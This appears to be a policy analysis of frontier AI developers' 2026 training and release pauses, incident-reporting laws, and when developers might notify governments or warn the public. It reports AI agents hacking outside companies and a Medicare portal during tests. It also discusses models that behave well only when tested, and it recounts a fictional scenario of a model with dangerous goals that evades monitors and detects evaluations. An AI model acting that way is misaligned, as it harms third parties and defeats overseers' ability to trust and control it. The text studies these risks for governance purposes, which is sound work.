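The first pause concerned finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

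Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the time would mainly go toward protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and improving the model's alignment. He said that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

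The company planned a good deal of safety and security work for those weeks. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports that it was replacing outside software with its own and checking significant new training methods for safety before using them. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

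These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the postponed run does. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Lifland estimates that the postponement alone gains only days. Researchers who have moved to security work are no longer improving the methods that the postponed run will use. The effect depends on how long they stay there, and Anthropic could move them back.

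### How the 14-day wait works

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He described it as an experiment that might grow longer, and he wants a law requiring a much longer wait.

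Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so the progress they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 10 per cent faster, they lose about 1.3 days of progress at the faster pace over a 14-day wait. If it would double the speed of research, they lose seven. The rule therefore delays research only a little while each model improves modestly on the last. It causes much more delay when improvement is rapid, which is when the public would most want Anthropic to keep the rule and its managers would have most reason to drop it.

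Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. The company's plans show how hard the two can be to separate. Anthropic says it is improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, but better environments and cleaner data can also make a model more capable. If staff use a new model for this work on its third day, they could honestly call it safety research and still speed up the next model.

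Amodei's essay allows that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches points out that the essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among the evaluators that already have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. That access could let them compare the date training ended with the date of the first research job that used the model, and publish whether Anthropic had kept the rule.

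### Was the November delay real?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that nobody outside will see the run begin either. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes suggests that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and might have meant to spend the following weeks on the later stages of their training anyway.

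Other commenters there replied that the company had little reason to pretend. One argued that a false pause would sacrifice trust for very minor gains, and another expected an employee to expose the lie. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers as a loss beyond the delay. These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they don't fully answer Archimedes, because Anthropic could have postponed a real date when doing so was convenient. Only its internal plans for computing power would show how much it gave up.

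Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors before the essay appeared. Its prospectus of 26 October said the company had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership in safety.

The prospectus both supports and weakens Anthropic's case. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay when it was about to sell shares and slower progress might have put buyers off, which makes the delay harder to see as a publicity stunt. But the essay deserves less credit for announcing a sacrifice that investors had known about for five weeks. Its new information was mainly the 14-day wait,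 the staff transfers and the offer to extend the delay.

Tech Trenches also finds that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly appeared close to product launches and financing, though it says it can't prove that anyone planned this. In June, for example, an essay on AI building AI appeared three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. The pattern is weak evidence of intent, because Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have come close to a launch or financing.

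### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had been trading for only 11 days, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Critics could reasonably ask whether the delay was a sacrifice if investors rewarded it.

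The rise isn't enough to answer that question, because the delay was already in the prospectus and investors should have taken it into account before 30 November. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Tech Trenches, which reports a rise of about 7 per cent that morning, says it can't separate this buying from the effect of the essay. The share price was volatile too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

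Investors did not visibly punish the company, which is a mildly encouraging sign that shareholders will not prevent every pause. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and investors already knew about it. A year without a new model would be a much harder test.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. thezvi gives a more mixed account, in which the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. The November delay could be an example of the first or the last, depending on how real the threat of theft was. If Anthropic expected thieves to take its next model, it had a commercial reason to secure the weights before training it.

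### Duty or discretion

None of these pauses was clearly required by a written commitment. OpenAI's came closest, because the company had promised to halt development at the Critical threshold. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach that level in cybersecurity. But it did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, after it had restarted its largest training run. It is therefore not clear that the duty to halt applied during the pause.

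When Anthropic dropped its promise in February, one executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The company still paused unilaterally several times within the year, without evidence that competitors had slowed.

The threshold that Anthropic said in November it had met also cannot explain the pretraining delay, at least formally, because the company had chosen the delay by 26 October, two weeks before it announced that determination. Amodei described a new standard that the company set for itself, writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The hold on general release may overlap with the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, but even there Amodei described the standard for classifiers as the one "we believe more capable models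 require".

The developer alone decided when each pause would end, or will decide if it is still in force. The table shows what else differed.

| Pause | What could carry on | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning after Hugging Face | Other research and sales of released models | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | The attack, through METR's investigation, but not the pause |
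| OpenAI, September | Customers' use of released models, apparently | 11 days | OpenAI's account of its tests; outsiders could confirm the Brotli flaw |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Internal research with the model | February to June | Whether the model was on sale |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Nothing beyond its own account |
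| Anthropic, general release of new frontier models | Updates to Mythos and Fable | Until its classifiers improve | Little, because outsiders don't know which launches slipped |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | The dates, if embedded evaluators may report them |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Safety, security and alignment work | 14 days for each frontier model | The same, with a judgement about what counts as safety work |

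A pause in releasing a named product is the easiest kind to check, since anyone can see whether the company is selling it. Pauses in training matter more if the danger comes from agents escaping or from AI improving AI, but outsiders can barely see those pauses.

### The releases that went ahead, and whether rivals slowed

Both companies kept releasing products between these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* puts the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after the decision to delay pretraining.

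These launches are consistent with real pauses, because a model on sale in September finished most of its training earlier. For the same reason, any loss of revenue will come months after the pauses, when it may be hard to connect it to them.

Google also went ahead, and does not appear to have announced a pause of its own. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, it disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. Twelve days later it announced Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap, according to Constantin.

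Meta reported in August that its Muse AI had hacked another company after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access during a test. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed Muse's launch over safety concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. He did not link the delay to a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic.

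OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, but each was dealing with attacks by its own agents. There is no good evidence that any developer slowed in 2026 because a rival had done so, or that any became more reckless because a rival had paused.

That is only weak evidence that a pause can't set an example, because rivals had little chance to follow most of these pauses. Anthropic described its summer halt only after it had lasted several weeks, and Amodei did not explain the cost of holding back Mythos until four months after the hold ended. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which was less time than rivals would have needed to change their training plans. A pause that competitors hear about afterwards can make a developer's own systems safer, but it can't persuade competitors to join.

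The pretraining delay gives rivals a better opportunity to respond, since Anthropic announced it while it was still running. OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence the same day but did not announce a delay with it. By early December, no major developer appeared to have postponed a training run in reply. OpenAI had by then matched Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, a visible practice that gives up far less of a developer's lead than a six-week delay.

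## Notifying governments

A developer that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to carry on. A government could stop them all, but its officials need a reason to act, and the developer's staff usually learn of it before the officials do.

A promise to "inform the authorities" is too vague unless the developer decides beforehand which finding calls for notice and which government body it will tell. The most useful finding comes early, when staff cannot show that the next model is safe and don't expect to before a rival catches up. The choice of body matters because an office that handles emergencies in one state cannot restrain a company in another country.

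The deadline for notifying governments has to fit the developer's lead. The hypothetical developer is two months ahead, so officials notified in the first week have more than seven weeks to test the model and call in the rival, while officials notified in the eighth week have almost no time. The notice should include the test results, the remedies that staff have tried and the points they are unsure of, but it doesn't need the model's weights or training methods. The developer also has to say what it will do if nobody answers by a stated date.

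### Duties in force and on the way

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

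- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

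Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Stealing a model's weights would not trigger the duty if the thief had not yet used them, even though the theft could wipe out the developer's lead overnight.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

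New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours can start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives these reports and the quarterly summaries, and it must agree to any other schedule for the summaries.

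The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the shortest deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies have up to 15 days to report other incidents. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

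| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or a similar authority | The law gives the office no such power |
| California, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or as the company specifies | Office of Emergency Services | The same |
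| New York, incidents (from 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a similar authority to California's | Not on safety grounds |
| New York, internal use (from 2027) | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or as the office agrees | The same office | Not on safety grounds |
| EU, incidents | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office | Yes, through the Commission |
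| EU, new models | A model about to go on the market | Before release | AI Office | Yes, through the Commission |

The last column matters most for a developer that wants its rivals restrained. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, gain access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The two American states that require reports can fine a company for not filing them, but cannot make it or its rivals wait.

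### The report that no law requires

None of these laws requires a developer to report that it cannot make its next model safe while rivals go ahead. For example, staff at the invented developer suspect that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. This suspicion is not an incident under the state laws, because nobody has caught the model getting round its controls.

The quarterly summary comes closer to a warning. If staff were already using the model and had assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, the company would have to send California a summary. But it might not arrive for three months, a month after the rival had caught up. The company could also leave out that it had no remedy, that a rival was about to release a similar model, and what it planned to do. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the bill as having developers explain whether and how they manage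 catastrophic risks, which is more a duty to describe procedures than to give warning.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a notification commitment. Developers that sign it must forecast when their models will reach a higher risk tier than any so far. They must also reassess their safety framework if a foreseeable change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable, and send the AI Office any update to the framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. Officials who read these documents closely might anticipate a problem. The framework must also say whether, and by what process, governments' views influence the decision to proceed. A company may answer that they do not, but this part of the framework is a natural place for a notification commitment.

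Both states also limit the use of marginal risk. A developer's assessment may exclude dangerous information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the other source is another AI model, such as a rival's chatbot.

Even if a company in California reports nothing, its employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them. New York's amended act has no such provision, but it lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to require the missing report without passing another law.

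A large developer could also give a promise to notify governments some legal force by putting it in its published framework, because both states can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The companies' more ambitious promises are mostly in other documents, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic keeps separate from its compliance with California's law.

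### Voluntary channels

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, sometimes before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. They are probably the best first recipients for a worried developer's findings, because their staff already know how to test frontier models and could check the findings quickly. But neither can order a company to stop, and both depend on companies for access. At Seoul, developers also undertook to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with the company.

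Anthropic has made one specific promise to share its findings with officials, which applies when a model could stand in for the few specialists able to help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It will then identify the most worrying routes to such an attack, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share both with policymakers. This would be useful even if no rival slowed down, since health officials could watch for the same signs whichever model an attacker used. However, Anthropic sets no deadline and doesn't say which policymakers will receive them, and the promise covers only this kind of danger.

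For other dangers, Anthropic relies on publication. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Officials would learn of the problem when everyone else does. OpenAI decides case by case, checking whether the law requires it to report an incident and whether any other outreach is "advisable". Like Google DeepMind's aim to inform the authorities, this approach lets the company stay silent without breaking a commitment.

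The content of a notice matters as much as its timing. After Claude hacked into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. Misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it attacked the systems it found there. Officials who read only the company's explanation would have had no reason to ask about the model itself. A notice should therefore separate what happened from the developer's interpretation, and an outside evaluator should be free to send officials its own view.

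### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal, an online service of a public health insurance scheme, is the clearest test so far of how quickly a developer tells a government bad news. The breach took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, told the government on 10 September, and later acknowledged it at an Australian parliamentary hearing.

Officials therefore heard about the event 84 days after it happened, which is longer than the hypothetical developer's whole lead. For part of that time OpenAI did not know about the event, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part. Officials heard 10 to 40 days after the company found out, depending on when in August that was.

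At that speed, OpenAI would have missed most of the deadlines described above. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches no matter when in August it learned of the breach. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the breach on or after 26 August.

The state deadlines would probably not have applied to the break-in. New York's law was not yet in force, and under California's law a break-in is a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. A report to the Office of Emergency Services would also have gone to the wrong people, since that office does not run the portal. A useful commitment would be to tell the owner of an affected system as well as the regulator, and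 to count the days from the first reasonable suspicion.

The case is only a partial guide. OpenAI had to tell a government with an obvious interest about something that had already happened. Reporting that a future model may be unsafe is harder, because the company has to reveal an unreleased product, the evidence is open to argument, and nobody outside will discover the problem if the company says nothing. A developer that takes weeks to report a completed breach is unlikely to report an uncertain danger any faster unless it has already decided who will send the notice and when.

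### A government that knows and does not act

On 26 September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures have companies check themselves and do not require them to warn the government. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding.

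The White House has also resisted state reporting requirements. In February it told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate. A December 2025 executive order had already set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

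Congress might give officials more power and information. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, says the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to the missing report.

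Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith reported on the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

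Companies share some responsibility for the government's inaction. Amodei notes that he publicly argued in June for a government power to block model releases, when the idea was much less popular. But Anthropic later gave Congress a draft bill that, in Calvin's reading, would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Calvin also criticises Anthropic for commenting, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts that the company could have handled both better. Officials who have heard that Anthropic must stay in front have little reason to slow it down when it next gives a warning.

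A developer should therefore plan for the government not to respond. The hypothetical company could notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the first week, asking it to test both the company's model and the rival's and to answer within 30 days. If no answer came, the company could brief members of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The company would still hold its model back while the lead lasted, and after that its board would have to publish its reasons for any release.

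Telling more than one branch of government also protects against a department that withholds what it knows. Lau and colleagues describe a dispute over exports of AI chips to China in which the chairman of a House committee published Commerce Department licensing records showing approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. Members of Congress could ask about those approvals only once they had the records.

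A plan for what to do if a government does not respond also matters because notifying officials takes little effort, and a company can use it as an excuse. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must describe its engagement with policymakers in its Risk Report, so an unanswered letter could become part of the case for going ahead. Notifying a government does not reduce the danger if the developer then does exactly what it would have done anyway.

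### Secrecy, seizure and a faster race

Notifying a government could make matters worse if officials respond badly. They might classify the finding, which would keep other developers from learning from it and the public from judging the government's response. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since companies will be franker in private and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively, but annual summaries are too slow for a two-month lead. The developer would be better protected by writing a short public version before it sends the full notice, while it is still free to do so.

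A government that learns of a dangerous new ability could also press the developer to hand over the model for military use, or take control of the project. Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War in February 2026, and Amodei says the company's public stance could have seriously damaged its future. Limiting the notice to safety findings would reduce the risk of a government demanding the model or taking over the project, and telling legislators as well as the executive would make a quiet takeover harder. These precautions cannot eliminate the risk, but a company that doubts it can control its own model has a weak case for keeping the matter from an elected government.

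The objection about racing is that officials may focus on a model's ability and ignore the danger. They might then urge every company to move faster, or the news might leak and lead a foreign rival to speed up. This risk depends on how much the notice adds to what people already know. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its automated R&D threshold, and any foreign government could read the filing. A private notice that staff could not control a model would have given a rival little more to pursue. A notice describing a new method or an ability that nobody had suspected would add much more.

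The three developers in the earlier example have risks of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and a joint risk of 16.2 per cent. If the most careful developer notifies a government, which then makes the other two halve their risks, the joint risk falls by 7 percentage points to 9.2 per cent. If notification instead speeds up the race and raises the others' risks by a fifth, the joint risk rises by 2.7 points to 18.9 per cent. On these rough figures, notification is worthwhile unless it is more than about two and a half times as likely to speed up the race as to bring useful action.

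Given the administration's stance in late 2026, a developer could reasonably fear that the odds are worse than that in Washington. It would have less reason to fear this with the European AI Office, whose parent body, the European Commission, can have a model recalled, or with Britain's AI Security Institute, which could confirm the finding but has no power over the American companies. The developer can choose whom to notify based on the danger, provided it has prepared the contacts and a draft notice in advance.

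## Raising a public alarm

Officials can classify a private notice, ignore it or use it to speed up a race. A developer that fears this, or has received no answer, can warn the public instead. A public alarm reaches legislators, rival companies' staff and foreign governments at the same time, and nobody can suppress it. But the developer has to persuade people who cannot see inside the company and know it has products to sell.

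### The alarm in "Core Views"

The clearest commitment to raise an alarm appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the company's first scaling policy. Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

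Anthropic wrote that its role in the pessimistic scenario would be to provide "as much evidence as possible" that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could work together to prevent dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, which it did not define, it might instead join a collective effort on safety research, "halting AI progress in the meantime".

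This commitment specifies an action but no usable trigger for it. Anthropic gave one indicator, the failure of its own techniques for making AI safe, without saying how many failures would count, over what period, or who would decide. It also warned that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". A model that passes very hard tests may be safe, or it may be clever enough to pretend to be safe. Anthropic thought most methods could hardly distinguish these cases, and hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would.

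In 2023, when interpretability was at a very early stage, that was a fair reason for leaving the trigger open. But Anthropic's policy of July 2026 still has thresholds only for what a model can do and how much people rely on it, and none for the discovery that safety techniques don't work. The nearest provision is Anthropic's promise to acknowledge in its periodic Risk Reports when it thinks certain models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. A frank acknowledgment there would be useful, but it falls short of a public alarm.

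Critics have compared Anthropic's 2023 "Core Views" with Amodei's later statements. In "Core Views", Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in one of the worse scenarios until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Amodei has since said that he does not advocate pausing the technology or think a pause is possible, given rival states and the trillions of dollars of capital that would oppose it. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi reads that essay as warning that AI might kill everyone while refusing to call for anything that would require too great a sacrifice.

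The two positions are compatible, since a company can take a possibility seriously before it has enough evidence to convince anyone else, but they differ on where the burden of proof lies. If the company requires strong evidence of danger before it acts, it may never raise an alarm in the scenario it described in 2023, in which the danger is hard to spot.

### Why listeners believe some alarms and not others

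Outsiders have to judge from a company's behaviour whether the danger is real. How much a signal should change their minds depends on how much more likely they are to see it if the danger is real than if it isn't. In the invented figures below, outsiders initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real.

| What listeners see | Chance of seeing it if the danger is real | Chance of seeing it if the danger is not real | Their belief afterwards |
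|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning from the company | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| An indefinite pause on its best product | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| A general warning that an independent evaluator confirms | 72% | 6% | 75% |
| An indefinite pause and the evaluator's confirmation | 24% | 0.3% | 95% |

The general warning has little effect because a company that only wanted attention might well issue it too. The pause is more convincing because few companies would give up so much for a false alarm. On these figures, an evaluator's confirmation persuades listeners slightly more than the pause does, provided the evaluator would have been willing to report finding nothing.

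When other researchers can repeat a test or examine the model, outsiders have less need to guess at the company's motives. But a detailed account of what frightened the company may show a reckless rival how to produce more of it. The company can instead give the details to an evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion, which is one reason independent confirmation matters so much.

People who believe an alarm still need to know how to respond. If the hypothetical developer announced only that its next model might be unsafe, a sympathetic legislator would have no proposal to vote for. The developer could instead ask its rival to hold back any comparable model until both had passed the same outside test, and ask Congress to authorize requiring that test. It could also promise to hold back its own model for two months while it waited for an answer. Everyone could then see whether the others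 had agreed and when the alarm was over.

### An imagined pause and a reply to it

No frontier developer has yet stopped work to raise an alarm, so the most detailed accounts of such a pause are fictional. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a 2026 April Fool's story on LessWrong, is written as a news report, and its quotations from real politicians and executives are invented.

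In the story, Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely but keeps selling its existing ones. It explains only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models at that level. AI-related public companies lose more than $800 billion in value within 48 hours, and analysts estimate that Anthropic has lost $150 billion to $250 billion. A bill to halt data centre construction gains eight new sponsors. Five countries call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses concern. OpenAI offers jobs to Anthropic's staff, and none of Anthropic's rivals stops training.

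The story's author wanted to answer the claim that a lone pause would achieve nothing because worse developers would move ahead. In the comments, the author conceded that the reactions in the story came implausibly fast and were unlikely to all happen together. The author also put the chance of adequate legislation below 50 per cent, even if governments made a serious effort.

One commenter objected that a pause announcement has already failed if it leaves the public wondering why the developer paused. The commenter cited OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid, gave no proof, and was not believed. Anthropic's 2023 post supports this objection, since the company called it "essential" to develop compelling evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous.

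Thomas Kwa, another commenter, imagined how a competent pause might go. His fictional Anthropic has three independent arguments that a model is safe: it can't cause a catastrophe, it has no goal of causing one, and people would catch it trying. The company needs evidence that at least two of these have failed at once, which comes close to the trigger missing from "Core Views". In the scenario, all three fail. The model keeps finding security holes in the company's own code, has coherent and dangerous goals, and reasons in a form that its monitors can't read.

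The company has a two-month lead and is losing perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, so it tries the cheapest remedies first. Staff adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. They use three copies of an older model to monitor each copy of the new one, which quadruples the cost of running it, and they train against the specific bad goals they have seen. They then redo a stage of training with new data meant to improve the model's behaviour, but the results are inconclusive because the model can detect when it is being tested. After three weeks, 40 per cent of the company's staff are working on the problem, and further remedies fail too.

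With one month of the lead left, many employees want to release one of the inconclusive versions. Amodei decides to pause alone, indefinitely and in public. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR review the evidence, and Anthropic presents it to its rivals at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Anthropic already knows through back channels that some of them have seen worrying signs in their own models. Amodei then testifies to Congress beside someone from the British institute and brings a draft policy that would make every company pause. A week later he addresses the United Nations. Kwa claims only that sensible government action would then be "at least on the table".

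In Kwa's sequence, the failed remedies are evidence, the outside reviewers confirm it, the draft policy is a specific request, and the falling share value is the cost. The original story lacked all four. But collecting the evidence uses up half the lead. A real company could shorten this by bringing in the reviewers during the first week, while its own staff were still trying remedies.

The clarity of the evidence in Kwa's story is less realistic. His researchers verify that the model has dangerous goals, but a real company seems more likely to end up in Karnofsky's grey zone, where it can show neither safety nor danger. Kwa also doubted that the original story put the world on track to stop OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thinks China mostly does not believe in extinction from AI and mainly wants relief from export controls. He expects that if Anthropic paused, its safety research would collapse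 because it couldn't afford computing power.

Another commenter liked the idea that companies would learn about each other's problems but wanted something more reliable than back channels. The commenter suggested a system in which each chief executive could privately register that they were worried enough to discuss a pause, though not to pause alone. If two registered, the system would put them in touch. A worried executive wouldn't have to speak first, but the system wouldn't help if only one company was worried.

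### Four warnings in 2026

The AI employees' petition "Pacing the Frontier" came first, in July. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that Amodei also signed and that the signatories wanted Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. The request was specific enough for a government to act on, and because the signatories worked for competing companies, it was hard to dismiss as one company's advertising. But signing required little sacrifice from each of them, and nobody had to stop work. Amodei took up the idea in his September essay, but the president refused to slow the industry.

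Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Straits Times, he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

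Coxon offered testimony about what insiders believe, which outsiders could not check against any test result. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave him some confirmation. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent over the next decade and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan to ensure that superhuman AI would obey its creators, though he thought the danger from current models was low.

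Senator Bernie Sanders quickly promised legislation, and later that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until there was a federal regulator. Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so Coxon gave him a reason to act more than he changed his mind. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for a slower industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes this as a response to Coxon, but four days is a short time to write a detailed plan, so Amodei may have begun it earlier.

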